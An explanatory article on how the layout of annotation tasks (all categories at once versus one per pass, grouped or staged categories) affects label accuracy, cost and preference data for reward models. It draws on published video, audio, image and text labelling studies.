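# Holistic and per-item annotation: how the layout of a labelling task affects human labels and preference data

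## What do "holistic" and "per-item" mean when people label data?

Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning categories to texts, images, recordings and other material so that a computer program can learn from the result or researchers can test a program against it. Most projects have a list of categories. A moderation team may want to know whether a post contains hate speech or a threat, and a video archive may want to know which of a hundred activities appear in a clip. Whoever designs the labelling form has to decide how to present the list. In a holistic scheme, the labeller sees all the categories together while judging an example (the thing to label, such as a text, a clip or an AI system's answer). In a per-item scheme, the labeller sees each category separately, on its own screen or in its own reading of the example. "Item" here means a category, not the example.

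Take an invented case. Someone asks an AI assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and whether it can go in the freezer. The assistant replies, in one short sentence, that rice keeps in the fridge for two weeks. A developer wants people to check this answer for four faults. Under a holistic scheme the form might look like this, with the question and the answer printed above it:

> Which of these faults does the answer have? Tick all that apply.
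>
> - ☐ It gets a fact wrong
> - ☐ It leaves out part of what the user asked
> - ☐ It could lead to harm
> - ☐ It contains needless padding

Under a per-item scheme the labeller would go through four screens, each with the question and the answer at the top:

> - Screen 1: Does the answer get a fact wrong? Yes / No
> - Screen 2: Does the answer leave out part of what the user asked? Yes / No
> - Screen 3: Could the answer lead to harm? Yes / No
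> - Screen 4: Does the answer contain needless padding? Yes / No

Two weeks is far too long to keep cooked rice, so a careful labeller will mark the answer as wrong, incomplete and risky, but not padded, in either layout. A hurried labeller might tick the first box on the single form, feel that the job is done and never think about the freezer. That is harder to do on the four screens, but the labeller has to read the answer four times or remember it.

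The two forms also differ in response format as well as layout, since annotators tick boxes on one and must answer yes or no on the other. "Per-item" can mean either that one person works through all four screens or that four people take one each.

### Five choices behind the two names

Most people who contrast the two schemes mean the number of categories visible at once, which is a matter of degree. In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) asked crowd workers about household activities in short videos, using forms with 1 to 52 questions per viewing. A form with five questions is holistic compared with a form with one, but close to per-item compared with a form with 52.

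Labelling designs also differ in how many people cover the list. Stureborg, Dhingra and Yang (2023), in *Interface Design for Crowdsourcing Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Annotations*, had workers label the concerns about vaccines raised in passages from anti-vaccination websites. They treat how the work is divided separately from how the form looks. A pass is one reading or viewing of an example by one labeller, with the questions that follow it. In their single-pass designs, one worker gets every category. In their multi-pass designs, several workers read the same passage and each answers for a few categories. More passes mean more readings to pay for, but they let a manager match questions to people. Gandhi and Strubell (2026), in *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation*, argue for splitting complicated text annotation this way, so that each sub-task goes to the cheapest labeller who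 can do it adequately and experts do only the parts that need them. With the rice answer, a food-safety specialist could take the question about harm and almost anyone could take the one about padding.

A single labeller with four questions to answer about each of fifty answers can finish all four on one answer before moving to the next, or she can check all fifty for factual errors and then go through them again for omissions. Both are per-item schemes. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tried both orders on tweets, which labellers judged for hate speech and offensive language. In two of the five layouts, the labeller answered the two questions on successive screens for each tweet. In two others, the labeller went through a whole batch of up to 50 tweets for one category and then through the same batch for the other. The fifth layout put both categories on one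 screen. *A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications* (2021) divides image-labelling interfaces into "tagging" and "browsing", and browsing suits work on a single concept across many pictures. In one variant, software first clusters pictures that look alike and the user gives the whole cluster one label.

Forms also differ in whether every category needs an answer. In a tick-all form the labeller marks only the categories that apply, while a forced-choice form requires a yes or no for each one. The holistic form for the rice answer could have had a yes and a no beside each of its four lines. An empty box in a tick-all form may mean that the labeller looked for the fault and did not find it, or that the labeller never considered it. Snorkel AI's *Label form questions*, part of the documentation for a commercial labelling tool, describes a form that avoids this ambiguity by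 giving each category buttons for "present", "absent" and "abstain". Each category normally starts at "abstain", so one that nobody touched is not recorded as a "no".

The last choice is whether to collect separate labels or a single overall judgement. Every form described so far yields separate labels, but the developer could instead ask, "Overall, how good is this answer, from 1 to 7?" People who grade essays and language tests also call that "holistic", which gives the word a second meaning. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (2024), which deals with the grading of second-language learners, uses "holistic" for a single overall score and "analytic" for several sub-scores, each with its own criteria. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) applies the same two terms to the written instructions that language models use to grade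 texts. In this usage, the form with four tick boxes is analytic, even though its layout is holistic. It is safer to keep "holistic scheme" for the layout and call the single judgement an "overall verdict".

An overall verdict conceals its own reasons. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) puts this in symbols, for a judge who compares two answers on several criteria at once. Suppose the judge implicitly gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Pick one criterion, *m*, and write Δ*ₘ* for the gap between the two answers on it and α*ₘ* for its weight. The overall gap is then

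α*ₘ*Δ*ₘ* + *Zₘ*

where *Zₘ* is the combined contribution of all the other criteria. Say there are four criteria with a weight of 0.25 each. Answer A beats answer B by two points on correctness and loses to it by one point on each of the other three. The overall gap is 0.25 × 2 − 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the verdict goes to B, and anyone who sees only the verdict has no means of telling that A was the more correct answer. Separate labels would have kept that fact. They would also have left somebody with the job of deciding how much correctness matters, which the overall verdict had already done.

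A form can ask for both. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) includes a judging prompt titled "Holistic Preference" that asks for scores from 1 to 7 on separate qualities of two answers, then for an overall preference, letting the judge weigh the qualities as it sees fit. The separate scores may not be independent, because an overall impression can influence them (the halo effect).

Studies of labelling rarely change one of these five things alone. When Sigurdsson and colleagues cut their form from 52 questions to one, 52 workers had to watch the clip instead of one, so the number of visible categories and the number of people changed together. Kern and colleagues had the same labeller judge both categories in every layout. But their one-screen layout was a tick-all-that-apply form with a "neither" option, while their other layouts asked about each category in turn, so moving from one screen to two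 changed the answer format as well as the number of visible categories.

The studies also held different things constant. Sigurdsson and colleagues sized their batches to take about 150 seconds each and paid the same for every batch. Stureborg and colleagues fixed the total budget, so they paid more for a reading that came with more categories. Kern and colleagues paid by the hour. Averaging the results would be a mistake, because a result in favour of per-item labelling in one study neither confirms nor contradicts a result in another until it is clear which choice produced it.

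### Counting right and wrong labels

To compare labelling schemes, researchers need to count two kinds of labelling error. Suppose a labeller checks 1,000 AI answers for factual errors, and we know which answers contain them.

| | Answer has an error | Answer has no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller ticked the box | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Labeller left it blank | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

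The base rate is the share of examples that truly belong to the category, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, here 60 of the 80 ticks, or 75%. Recall is the share of true cases that the labeller found, here 60 of 100, or 60%. A cautious labeller who ticks only the glaring errors tends to have high precision and low recall, while an eager one tends to have low precision and high recall.

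F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 0.67 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures. If a labeller ticked every box, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%, the ordinary average would be 0.55 but the F1 would be 0.18.

Plain accuracy, the share of all boxes filled in correctly, is 94% in the table, but a labeller who ticked nothing would score 90%. Long lists of categories make this problem worse. The videos that Sigurdsson and colleagues used had an average of 3.7 labelled activities each, out of 157 possible ones, so an empty form would be about 98% correct by those labels.

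Stureborg and colleagues compute F1 for each category and take the unweighted mean (a "macro" average), so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

These measurements require a set of correct labels for comparison, which researchers obtain in different ways. Three members of Stureborg's team labelled 200 passages separately, discussed their disagreements, and took a majority vote on those they couldn't resolve. Sigurdsson and colleagues measured recall against the labels that came with the videos. To measure precision, they sent the workers' labels to a second round, in which people had to mark when the activity took place in the clip or report that it was absent. Kern and colleagues compared their layouts only with each other, on the ground that correct labels are hard to define for hate speech.

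### Why agreement is not accuracy

Where no true answers are available, researchers usually measure agreement, meaning how often labellers give the same answer to the same question. The raw percentage is misleading for the same reason that plain accuracy is. If the columns of the table now stand for a second labeller's answers instead of the truth, the two labellers agree on 940 of 1,000 answers, or 94%. But one ticks 8% of the boxes and the other 10%, so even if both ticked at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.90 = 83.6% of the answers.

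Chance-corrected measures take that into account. Teaching slides from UMass explain that labellers who agree only at the chance rate should score 0, and that any higher score shows how much of the gap between chance and full agreement they have closed. For the table, this score, called Cohen's kappa, is (0.94 − 0.836) ÷ (1 − 0.836), or 0.63. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but can also handle more than two labellers and missing answers. The base rate affects kappa a good deal. If both people had ticked half the boxes and still agreed on 94% of them, kappa would have been 0.88.

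A high kappa does not show that the labels are right. If two labellers both believe that rice keeps for two weeks, both will pass the assistant's answer as correct, and they will agree perfectly. Gandhi and Strubell note that labellers can share the same prejudices, so agreement is necessary for valid labels but not sufficient. They add that language models used as labellers may agree merely because they learned from similar data. Disagreement is also ambiguous, since it can come from carelessness or a vague definition, but Stureborg and colleagues point out that readers may simply have different concerns about the same passage.

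### From judgements to a reward model

Many labels on AI answers are also used to train other models. These labels are usually preference comparisons, in which a labeller sees two answers to the same request and says which is better. Developers use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that takes a request and an answer and gives the answer a single score for quality. They adjust the reward model so that the preferred answer in each comparison scores higher than the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the next step, in which the new model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the new model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read those answers, and any habit of the labellers that is built into the reward model's scores carries over to the new model.

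Labellers can also give attribute ratings, which are scores for named qualities of an answer such as correctness or helpfulness, or say how strongly they prefer one answer to another. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce both to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training, so a pair rated 5 and 2 looks the same as a pair rated 4 and 3. Suppose a second assistant had answered the rice question with the right number of days, several paragraphs of padding and nothing about the freezer. A labeller who checks both answers for the four faults produces eight labels, while one who compares them produces a single label, that the second answer is better. The reward model then has to learn from thousands of other pairs whether the labeller preferred that answer for the correct number or for the extra paragraphs.

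## Which is cheaper for the same accuracy, one question per reading or many?

A holistic scheme requires fewer readings, but an annotator with a long list of questions may miss things that an annotator with a single question would have caught. The money saved can pay for a second and third annotator to answer the same list, so a fair comparison measures both schemes' precision and recall at the same budget.

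### One question or 52 after each video

Sigurdsson and colleagues made this comparison with a list of 157 household activities. To shorten the form, they sorted 138 of the activities into 33 groups by the object involved and left the other 19, such as laughing, ungrouped, which gave 52 opening questions. A worker who ticked the box for "interacting with a book" then had to say whether the person was opening it, closing it, holding it and so on. The clips lasted 30 seconds on average and played at double speed.

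The first experiment used 140 clips. A round was complete when every question about a clip had one answer, whether the answers came from one worker or from 52.

| One complete round | 1 question per viewing | 52 questions per viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Working time per clip | 8.61 minutes | 1.10 minutes |
| Recall | 56.3% | 45.0% |
| Precision | 81.0% | 86.4% |

Recall dropped sharply once the form had more than five to seven questions, which Sigurdsson and colleagues connect with the number of things people can hold in short-term memory. The rise in precision is harder to explain. Most activities are absent from most clips, so workers with one question per clip answered "no" again and again, and workers told the researchers that this worried them. The researchers suspect that these workers began to tick boxes on weak evidence, while workers with the full list felt satisfied after a few ticks.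 This would explain why ticks fell from 5.36 per clip with single questions to 3.62 with the full list, but they would also have fallen if workers with long lists had overlooked more activities, so the explanation remains a guess.

### Where the time goes

Before the main experiments, Sigurdsson and colleagues timed workers on forms of different lengths and fitted a straight line to the results:

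T = 14.1 + 1.15Q

Here T is the time in seconds for one viewing and the questions after it, and Q is the number of questions. Watching takes 14.1 seconds and each answer takes 1.15. A full round needs 52/Q viewings, so its cost in seconds is

(52/Q) × (14.1 + 1.15Q) = 733/Q + 60

Answering takes 60 seconds with every form, and only the watching time depends on the number of questions per viewing. A round should take 793 seconds (about 13 minutes) with one question per viewing, 206 seconds with five, 88 seconds with 26, and 74 seconds with all 52. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few questions added to the form. Going from 26 to 52 saves only 14 seconds, and in a later experiment the researchers found almost no difference between those two forms in recall per minute of work.

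The line is roughly right for the full list (74 seconds predicted, 66 measured) but far too high for single questions (13 minutes predicted, 8.61 measured). The measured time works out to just under 10 seconds for each of the 52 viewings, and an average clip takes 15 seconds to play at double speed. Unless the clips in this sample were unusually short, many workers can't have watched to the end. Sigurdsson and colleagues noticed that people with a single question seemed to hurry through the video, and that people paused and rewound more as the list grew. So the per-item scheme took less time in this experiment than it would have with attentive viewers, and its recall may have been lower too.

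### How much do repeated passes find?

The full list lost eleven percentage points of recall in a single round but took about an eighth of the time. To work out what the saved time could buy, Sigurdsson and colleagues count an activity as present if at least one worker ticks it. Suppose one worker finds a share *r* of the true labels in time *t*, and the budget (now written T) pays for T/t workers. Each worker misses a given label with probability 1 − *r*. If their misses are independent of one another, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself T/t times, which gives

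Expected recall = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(T/t)

In 8.61 minutes, seven people can go through the full list. With *r* = 0.45, the formula gives an expected recall of 98%, compared with the 56.3% that workers who were asked single questions reached in the same time.

Real workers did not do as well as that, but they still did better with the full list. In a later experiment the researchers ran several rounds of each form, after giving the shorter forms some help (described below):

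| Form | Rounds | Minutes per clip | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 question per viewing | 1 | 7.1 | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| 5 questions per viewing | 2 | 6.2 | 74.8% | 74.6% |
| 52 questions per viewing | 3 | 3.8 | 76.7% | 83.8% |
| 52 questions per viewing | 5 | 6.3 | 85.3% | 81.2% |

Three rounds with the full list found ten percentage points more of the labels than one round of single questions, at about the same precision and in about half the time. The difference in recall was significant at the 1% level. At the study's pay of about $9.60 an hour, the labels for one clip would cost about $1.14 with single questions and 61 cents with three rounds of the full list. Two more rounds raised recall again but lowered precision from 83.8% to 81.2%, because a single person's mistaken tick is enough to add a wrong label.

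The formula is too optimistic, though. With *r* = 0.45, five passes should find 95% of the labels, but the workers found 85.3%, so they missed about three times as many as predicted. Some of the gap may come from the choice of clips, since the 45% and the 85.3% come from different samples. Recall on the same 26-question form, for example, was 54.2% on one set of 100 clips and 62.0% on another.

A comparison within the later experiment avoids that problem. After three passes, the workers had missed 23.3% of the labels. If the passes were independent and equally good, each would have found 38.5% of the remaining labels, and five passes would have missed only 8.8%. They actually missed 14.7%, so the fourth and fifth passes each found only about a fifth of the remaining labels.

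Shared misses would produce this pattern. Suppose half of the activities are obvious, so that 80% of workers see them, and half are so brief or obscure that only 10% do. The average is 45%, but after five passes workers will have found nearly all the obvious activities and only 41% of the obscure ones, or about 70% overall. The formula would still give 95%, because it uses only the average. Shared misses are a likely explanation for the shortfall, but this isn't proven, because errors in the reference labels would look the same: no number of viewers can find an activity that isn't in the clip.

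The reference labels also cover only some of the activities in each clip. When the researchers later labelled all 1,815 clips in their test set with the full form, the average number of activities per clip rose from 3.7 to 9.0. All the recall figures are based on the shorter list. The people who made the videos worked from scripts that included a few target activities, which may well be easier to notice than whatever else happened in the background. Recall for all the activities in the clips could therefore be lower with every form.

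### Could a better short form catch up?

A form with few questions might do badly only because of its design, so Sigurdsson and colleagues tried to improve one with three questions per viewing. They first broke up the long runs of "no" answers by repeating questions whose answer they knew to be "yes", until about a third of the answers should have been positive. On 150 clips, recall rose from 53.2% to 57.9% and precision from 79.0% to 81.3%, while the time per round fell from 4.6 to 3.6 minutes.

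That last figure makes the method look faster than it was, because it excludes the time spent on the repeated questions. Each clip had 26 of these on top of the original 52. If they took as long as the others, a round lasted about 5.4 minutes, which is longer than before. The 7.1 minutes for single questions in the later experiment exclude the same kind of work, so the per-item scheme probably took more time than the table shows. A project also needs some correct labels before it can plant known positives.

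The researchers then asked the same questions about every clip in a batch, so that a worker could keep three activities in mind and look for them each time. On 100 clips, precision rose from 77.7% to 81.4% and the time fell from 5.9 to 5.1 minutes, but recall fell from 70.4% to 67.2%. Sigurdsson and colleagues judged the trade worthwhile because, by their formula, using the saved time for more passes would raise recall to 72.3%. This conclusion depends on the independence assumption. If extra passes found only half as much as the formula predicts, as in the five-pass run, recall would be just below 70%, about the same as when the questions varied.

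With 26 questions per viewing, repeating the same questions lowered recall from 62.0% to 55.2% and slightly reduced precision. It shortened the round only slightly, from 1.6 minutes to 1.4. The researchers think that nobody can remember 26 questions anyway, and that familiarity gave workers a false sense of security.

Requiring a yes or no to every question did not improve the long form either, and asking workers to describe the clip in about 20 words added 36 seconds and left accuracy about the same. The best long version was still the plain one, with the questions in random order and boxes to tick. Workers didn't seem to mind it. Their average enjoyment, on a scale from 1 to 7, stayed between 5.0 and 5.3 across all the forms in the first experiment, where every batch of work took about the same time.

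### Longer examples widen the gap

The time model implies that the benefit of asking many questions per viewing should depend on how long the example takes to watch, since answering takes the same time in every layout. Sigurdsson and colleagues checked this by sorting the clips by length. For clips under 20 seconds, the form made little difference. For clips of 40 to 60 seconds, they compared the forms at 4.4 minutes of work per clip, enough for one round with five questions per viewing. Workers with the five-question form found 37.4% of the labels, and workers with the full list found 62.7%, with slightly higher precision.

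Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations*, point out that even a ten-second recording takes longer to tag than a picture because somebody has to listen to it. City recordings are harder still, because an engine, a siren and a jackhammer may all be audible at once.

Cartwright, Dove and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing Multi-label Audio Annotation Tasks with Citizen Scientists*, compared three ways of labelling such recordings with volunteers on Zooniverse, a citizen-science website. In the per-item version, volunteers listened for one class of sound at a time and gave a yes-or-no answer. In the holistic version, they labelled all the classes after a single listening. The third version used several listenings, arranged by a hierarchy of sounds, with several classes to label in each. The findings favour asking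 about several classes at once. Cartwright and colleagues note that yes-or-no labels for a single class are quick to collect, but the approach is hard to scale because every further class needs another pass. The result agrees with the video study, though Cartwright and colleagues discuss theirs in terms of volunteers' willingness to continue, which is the main limit when labellers are unpaid. The result may not hold for text, since Stureborg and colleagues got their highest F1 on written passages from a scheme with several passes.

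*SONYC-UST-V2* (2020), a collection of labelled recordings from a network of city noise sensors, also pools the answers of several listeners. Its baseline analysis counts a sound as present if any one volunteer ticked it, the same rule Sigurdsson and colleagues used. In earlier work with Zooniverse volunteers, the SONYC researchers had found that this rule raised recall without significantly lowering precision. Agreement between the volunteers was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36. When agreement is low, another listener can add sounds the others did not tick, but those additions may be wrong.

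*SONYC* (2018), an overview of the same noise project, reports that the value of additional annotators declined after the first five to ten, and that 16 annotators captured 90% of the gain in quality. Collecting more information in each pass may reduce the number of listeners needed. Méndez Méndez and colleagues asked listeners how confident they were in their yes-or-no answers, and by pooling these graded answers they matched the quality of ten people's labels with fewer people.

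When members of the noise project's own team labelled recordings for checking, they instead took each group of sound classes separately, according to *SONYC Urban Sound Tagging (SONYC-UST)*. All the test recordings have these verified labels, and a team can reasonably spend more time per recording on a limited set than on a whole collection.

### Pictures, where a second look is cheap

A person can grasp a picture in a fraction of a second, so returning to it with another question takes little time. *Scalable Multi-label Annotation* (Deng, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) relies on this. The study used 20,000 pictures and 200 categories of object. Workers were given one category at a time, with sample pictures, and looked through a large batch, clicking on each picture that showed an object in that category. Asking every question about every picture this way would take four million answers,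 not counting any checks.

Deng and colleagues cut the number of questions by starting with broad ones. If a picture contains no animal, that one answer also rules out cats, dogs and rabbits. For each question, they estimated how many labels the answer would settle on average, then divided by the human time needed to get a reliable answer. Their program selects the question with the highest ratio next. The best first question was whether the picture contained a mammal with claws or fingers, which settled 12 labels in 3 seconds. The question about living organisms settled almost 25 but took 7.9 seconds, so its ratio was slightly lower. Questions that needed more thought, such as whether something counts as school supplies, took up to three times as long as simple ones.

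The method needed between a sixth and a quarter of the labour of asking every question, with slightly higher F1. These savings come from a simulation of the full job, based on real workers' speed and mistakes on 100 pictures per category. The researchers add that the method saves little where categories are common and unrelated to one another. It also relies on pictures being quick to look at again, since every "yes" to a broad question leads to another question about the same picture. With a 30-second video, each further question would have required another viewing.

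Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, cut the time per picture even further. They showed workers a stream of pictures for a tenth of a second each and asked them to press a key whenever they saw, for example, a dog. Workers reacted 378 milliseconds late on average, after several more pictures had gone by. To work out which picture each keypress referred to, the researchers gave each worker a different random order and counted every keypress as evidence for the pictures shown shortly before it. A picture of a dog gets keypresses from several workers, while the pictures that follow it differ from one worker to the next.

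With five workers, precision was 97%, the same as for three people working at their own pace, but recall fell from 96% to 81%. With ten workers, recall was back at 96%. Some of the misses differed between people. When the task was to spot someone eating breakfast, some workers reacted to bowls of cereal and others to eggs, so adding workers helps in such a case. But Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021) report in a later book chapter, *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, that 72% of the missed pictures were untypical examples of their category. Every worker may miss a rare breed of dog, so the independence assumption is doubtful here too.

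The stream works at this speed only for things that stand out. When Krishna and colleagues asked workers to react to pictures without a dog, recall was 31%, and they had to show each picture for half a second to raise recall to 90%. Text also needed more time, a quarter of a second for a tweet and two seconds for an article of about 105 words. Two seconds is still much faster than the 14 seconds workers took per article at their own pace, but an extra pass over an article takes each worker twenty times as long as an extra pass over a picture at the original speed.

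### Checking the claimed savings

The main cost comparison in the 2016 study needs correcting because it counts only the time when pictures are on the screen. For each picture, three people at 1.7 seconds each spend 5.1 seconds, and five people at 0.1 seconds each spend half a second, so the fast method takes about a tenth of the time. But workers also have to read instructions and sit through a countdown. Krishna and colleagues paid $0.17 for a stream of 100 pictures and put the wage at $6 an hour. At that wage, $0.17 buys 102 seconds of work, while 100 pictures at full speed last 10 seconds. If the same rate applied to the fast streams, the saving in wages was far smaller than tenfold.

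In another test they sorted 2,000 pictures into ten categories. The ordinary method needs 20,000 yes-or-no answers from each worker, at 1.7 seconds per answer. The paper gives the total as 102,000 seconds "with 5 workers", but five workers would need 170,000. The stated total is correct for three workers, the number given in the description of the method, so the claimed speedup of about eight times still holds.

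The estimate for the larger set of 20,000 pictures and 200 categories has a more serious error. It counts one person per answer, or 6.8 million seconds for four million answers at 1.7 seconds each, but the stated design used three. With three, the ordinary method would take 20.4 million seconds and cost $34,000, not $11,333. The authors' own method, which combines the fast stream with broad questions, took 136,800 seconds, so on the stated design the saving would be about 149-fold, not 50-fold. The 2021 chapter repeats both errors.

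None of this settles whether a per-item scheme beats a holistic one for images. Deng et al. and Krishna et al. both compared a clever way of asking about one category at a time with a plain one, and neither group tried a form with all the categories on it. The closest evidence comes from short videos, where the number of questions hardly mattered. Sigurdsson et al. describe an image as a video of zero length and expect the two schemes to do equally well on images.

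### When one label per session pays

The per-item scheme can save labelling time, according to one of the makers of the labelling tool Prodigy. In *Multilabel text classification annotation approach*, a thread on the tool's support forum, a user named Brian asked whether to go through his texts once with the labels positive, negative and neutral, or three times with one label each. The maker replied that they normally recommend one label per session, because it needs far fewer clicks and the clicking time adds up. A labeller with a single question in mind can accept or reject each text with one action.

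The reply added a caveat for categories that exclude one another. A text marked positive cannot also be neutral, so the labeller should not have to reject the other categories by hand. A short program can enter the two rejections and leave the text out of later sessions. Krishna and colleagues did much the same when they sorted pictures, removing each one once it had a category. They also began with the most common category, so that as many pictures as possible dropped out early. With categories of similar size, this reduced the time by only about 5%.

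The forum advice comes from experience with a product, not from an experiment, but the time model shows when it should hold. A single question may be quicker to answer by some fixed amount, because the labeller doesn't have to search a list. With many categories, separate sessions save time only if this amount is larger than the time needed to read the example again. That is plausible for a picture or a three-word search query, but impossible for Sigurdsson's videos, where a viewing took 14.1 seconds and the whole answer only 1.15.

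Accuracy shifts the balance somewhat, because people overlook more with a long list and a project may need several rounds to make up for it. Let K be the number of categories, L the reading time, *a* the time per answer and *n* the number of rounds with the full list that match one round of separate questions. The full list costs *n*(L + K*a*) and the separate questions cost K(L + *a*). These are equal when

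L = (*n* − 1)K*a* / (K − *n*)

With 52 categories, 1.15 seconds per answer and two rounds of the full list, the break-even reading time is about 1.2 seconds. It rises to 2.4 seconds if the full list needs three rounds to match the accuracy of separate questions. Labelling one category at a time takes less time only for examples that people can read faster than the break-even time.

The longer an example takes to read, the more time it takes to make a separate pass for each category. A per-item scheme that works this way needs fifty minutes of listening to label a five-minute recording for ten categories. A holistic scheme could use the same fifty minutes to have nearly ten people each listen once and label all ten categories.

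## Does it help to group related categories or to ask in stages?

A project can also split a long list of categories into a few short groups, or ask about broad categories first and ask for details only after a "yes". Sigurdsson's and Cartwright's teams used this kind of hierarchy in some of their forms, but Stureborg's team set out to test whether the hierarchy itself helps.

### Six ways to label one passage

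Their list of vaccine concerns has five broad categories, such as "health risks" and "untrustworthy actors", which contain 19 specific ones, such as "harmful ingredients" and "profit motives". Crowd workers labelled 200 passages, each a few sentences long. Before starting, they read the definitions, worked through ten practice passages with corrections and took a three-question test. Each worker could use only one scheme, and the researchers collected three labels for every passage and category under each scheme.

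One passage accuses the CDC, the US public health agency, of spreading gloom because "nothing sells vaccines like panic". Two specific labels are correct for it: "profit motives", which falls under "untrustworthy actors", and "insufficient risk" (the claim that the disease isn't dangerous enough to justify a vaccine), which falls under "lack of benefits". The six schemes treat it as follows.

- **Flat full list.** One worker reads the passage, sees all 19 specific categories and should tick two.
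- **Full list under headings.** One worker sees both levels. The box for "profit motives" becomes active only after the worker ticks "untrustworthy actors".
- **Related groups.** The passage gets five separate readings, each with the specific categories from one heading. One worker chooses among incompetence, profit motives, censorship and conspiracy. Another should tick "insufficient risk", and the other three should tick nothing.
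- **Random groups.** There are again five readings, but "profit motives" might now appear beside "herd immunity" and "dangerous delivery".
- **Related groups with an opening question.** Each of the five readings begins with a yes-or-no question about the heading, and the specific categories appear only after a "yes".
- **Staged questions.** A first worker sees only the five headings. If that worker ticks "untrustworthy actors" and "lack of benefits", the passage gets two more readings, one for each group. If the first worker overlooks "lack of benefits", nobody is ever asked about "insufficient risk".

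Every scheme had the same fixed budget of about 65 cents per passage, which covered the three sets of labels. The scores below are for workers' individual labels, before any voting.

| Scheme | Pay per reading | Workers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged questions | 10.1 cents | 33 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Full list under headings | 21.6 cents | 7 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
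| Related groups | 4.3 cents | 41 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Related groups with an opening question | 4.3 cents | 29 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Flat full list | 21.6 cents | 10 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Random groups | 4.3 cents | 37 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

Workers with the full list ticked 0.9 categories per passage on average, while the five-reading schemes produced 1.5. Stureborg and colleagues suggest that people want to tick something on each passage, and that those with only a few options settle for a poor match. Sigurdsson's team suspected something similar about the workers who labelled their videos.

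### Why related categories belong together

The comparison between related and random groups is the cleanest in the study, because both schemes used five readings at the same pay and differed only in which categories were grouped together. Related groups raised F1 from 0.34 to 0.50, and the confidence intervals (0.29 to 0.43 and 0.45 to 0.55) do not overlap.

Most of the gain came from precision, which nearly doubled. Stureborg and colleagues think related categories help to define one another. A worker who sees "poor quality" research next to "lacking quantity" can tell that the first is about bad studies and the second about too few of them. But when "conspiracy" appears in a random group, without "profit motives" or "censorship" to choose instead, a worker may tick it for any passage that sounds suspicious of the authorities.

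Workers with random groups agreed with each other slightly more than workers with related groups. Their average chance-corrected agreement (Scott's pi, a relative of kappa) was 0.38, compared with 0.33. A project that had no correct labels and judged the schemes by agreement alone would have picked the worse one.

### Do headings help someone who sees the whole list?

The table's average F1 scores for workers with the full list, 0.46 without headings and 0.52 with them, are not directly comparable because they cover different categories. The average with headings includes five broad categories that were easier to get right and that the flat form did not ask about. It also leaves out "right to autonomy", which nobody using the form with headings ticked, so its recall was zero and its F1 was undefined.

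We can correct both problems using the scores for single categories, which Stureborg and colleagues give in an appendix. Both forms have an average F1 of 0.46 if we count only the specific categories that apply to at least one passage and score "right to autonomy" as zero. The two forms are also almost level in the study's regression analysis, at 0.08 and 0.07 above random groups, after adjusting for the difficulty of each worker's passages.

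Headings may still help with hard cases. The researchers sorted labels by how easily the team had agreed on the right answer. Both forms scored 0.58 on labels the team had agreed on at once, but the form with headings was ahead by 0.40 on labels that had needed discussion. This gap is very large, and it is strange that workers with headings did better on the harder labels than on the easy ones. The researchers offer some guesses but say the reason is unclear. Only 7 workers used one form and 10 used the other, so a few careful people could have produced this gap.

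### Filtering out the obvious negatives

Asking in stages gave an F1 of 0.57 on the specific categories, compared with 0.50 for related groups, even though the second-stage screens were identical to those used with related groups. The gain was mainly in precision, which rose by about seven points. Stureborg and colleagues argue that staging helped because people expect to find something and tick too many boxes when there is little to find. With related groups, only 3% of the boxes that workers saw should have been ticked. The first stage removed most of the irrelevant passages, which raised that share to 13% in the second stage.

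Precision would have risen even if the workers had not changed their behaviour. A worker might find 70% of true cases and wrongly tick 3% of the rest. If 30 of 1,000 boxes should be ticked, that worker makes 21 correct ticks and 29 false ones, for a precision of 42%. If 130 should be ticked, the same worker makes 91 correct ticks and 26 false ones, and precision is 78%. Passages that pass a filter are also harder to reject because they are at least on the right subject, which lowers precision. The comparison can't separate these effects from any improvement in the workers' judgement.

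Staged questions have the highest F1 in the table, but their regression coefficient is only 0.008, which means almost no advantage over random groups. The coefficient is small because the regression holds constant the share of true positives each worker saw, and staging works largely by changing that share. The share has its own coefficient of 0.54, so a rise from 3% to 13% predicts a gain in F1 of about 0.05, which is not included in the coefficient for staging.

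This explains only part of the low figure. Related groups have a coefficient of 0.13, and the staged scheme used the same groups in its second stage, so it should have kept some of that advantage. Poor answers in the first stage may have cancelled it out.

### What a missed first answer costs

The first-stage answers were poor. On average, workers who saw only the five headings found 47% of the broad categories that applied. Workers who saw the same headings with the specific categories listed underneath found 59%, with about the same precision. The heading "Lack of benefits", for example, is vague unless workers can see that it covers natural immunity and existing alternatives.

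A miss in the first stage removes every label below it. If the first stage has recall *r*₁ and the second has recall *r*₂, a specific label survives both with probability *r*₁ × *r*₂. First-stage workers found 46% of the cases of "untrustworthy actors", so of 100 passages that accuse somebody of a profit motive, about 46 would reach the second stage. Workers there found 63% of the profit motives they saw, which would leave 29 of the 100. Workers with related groups, who saw every passage, would find 59. Extra votes in the second stage cannot recover the 54 passages missed in the first, because no second-stage worker reads them.

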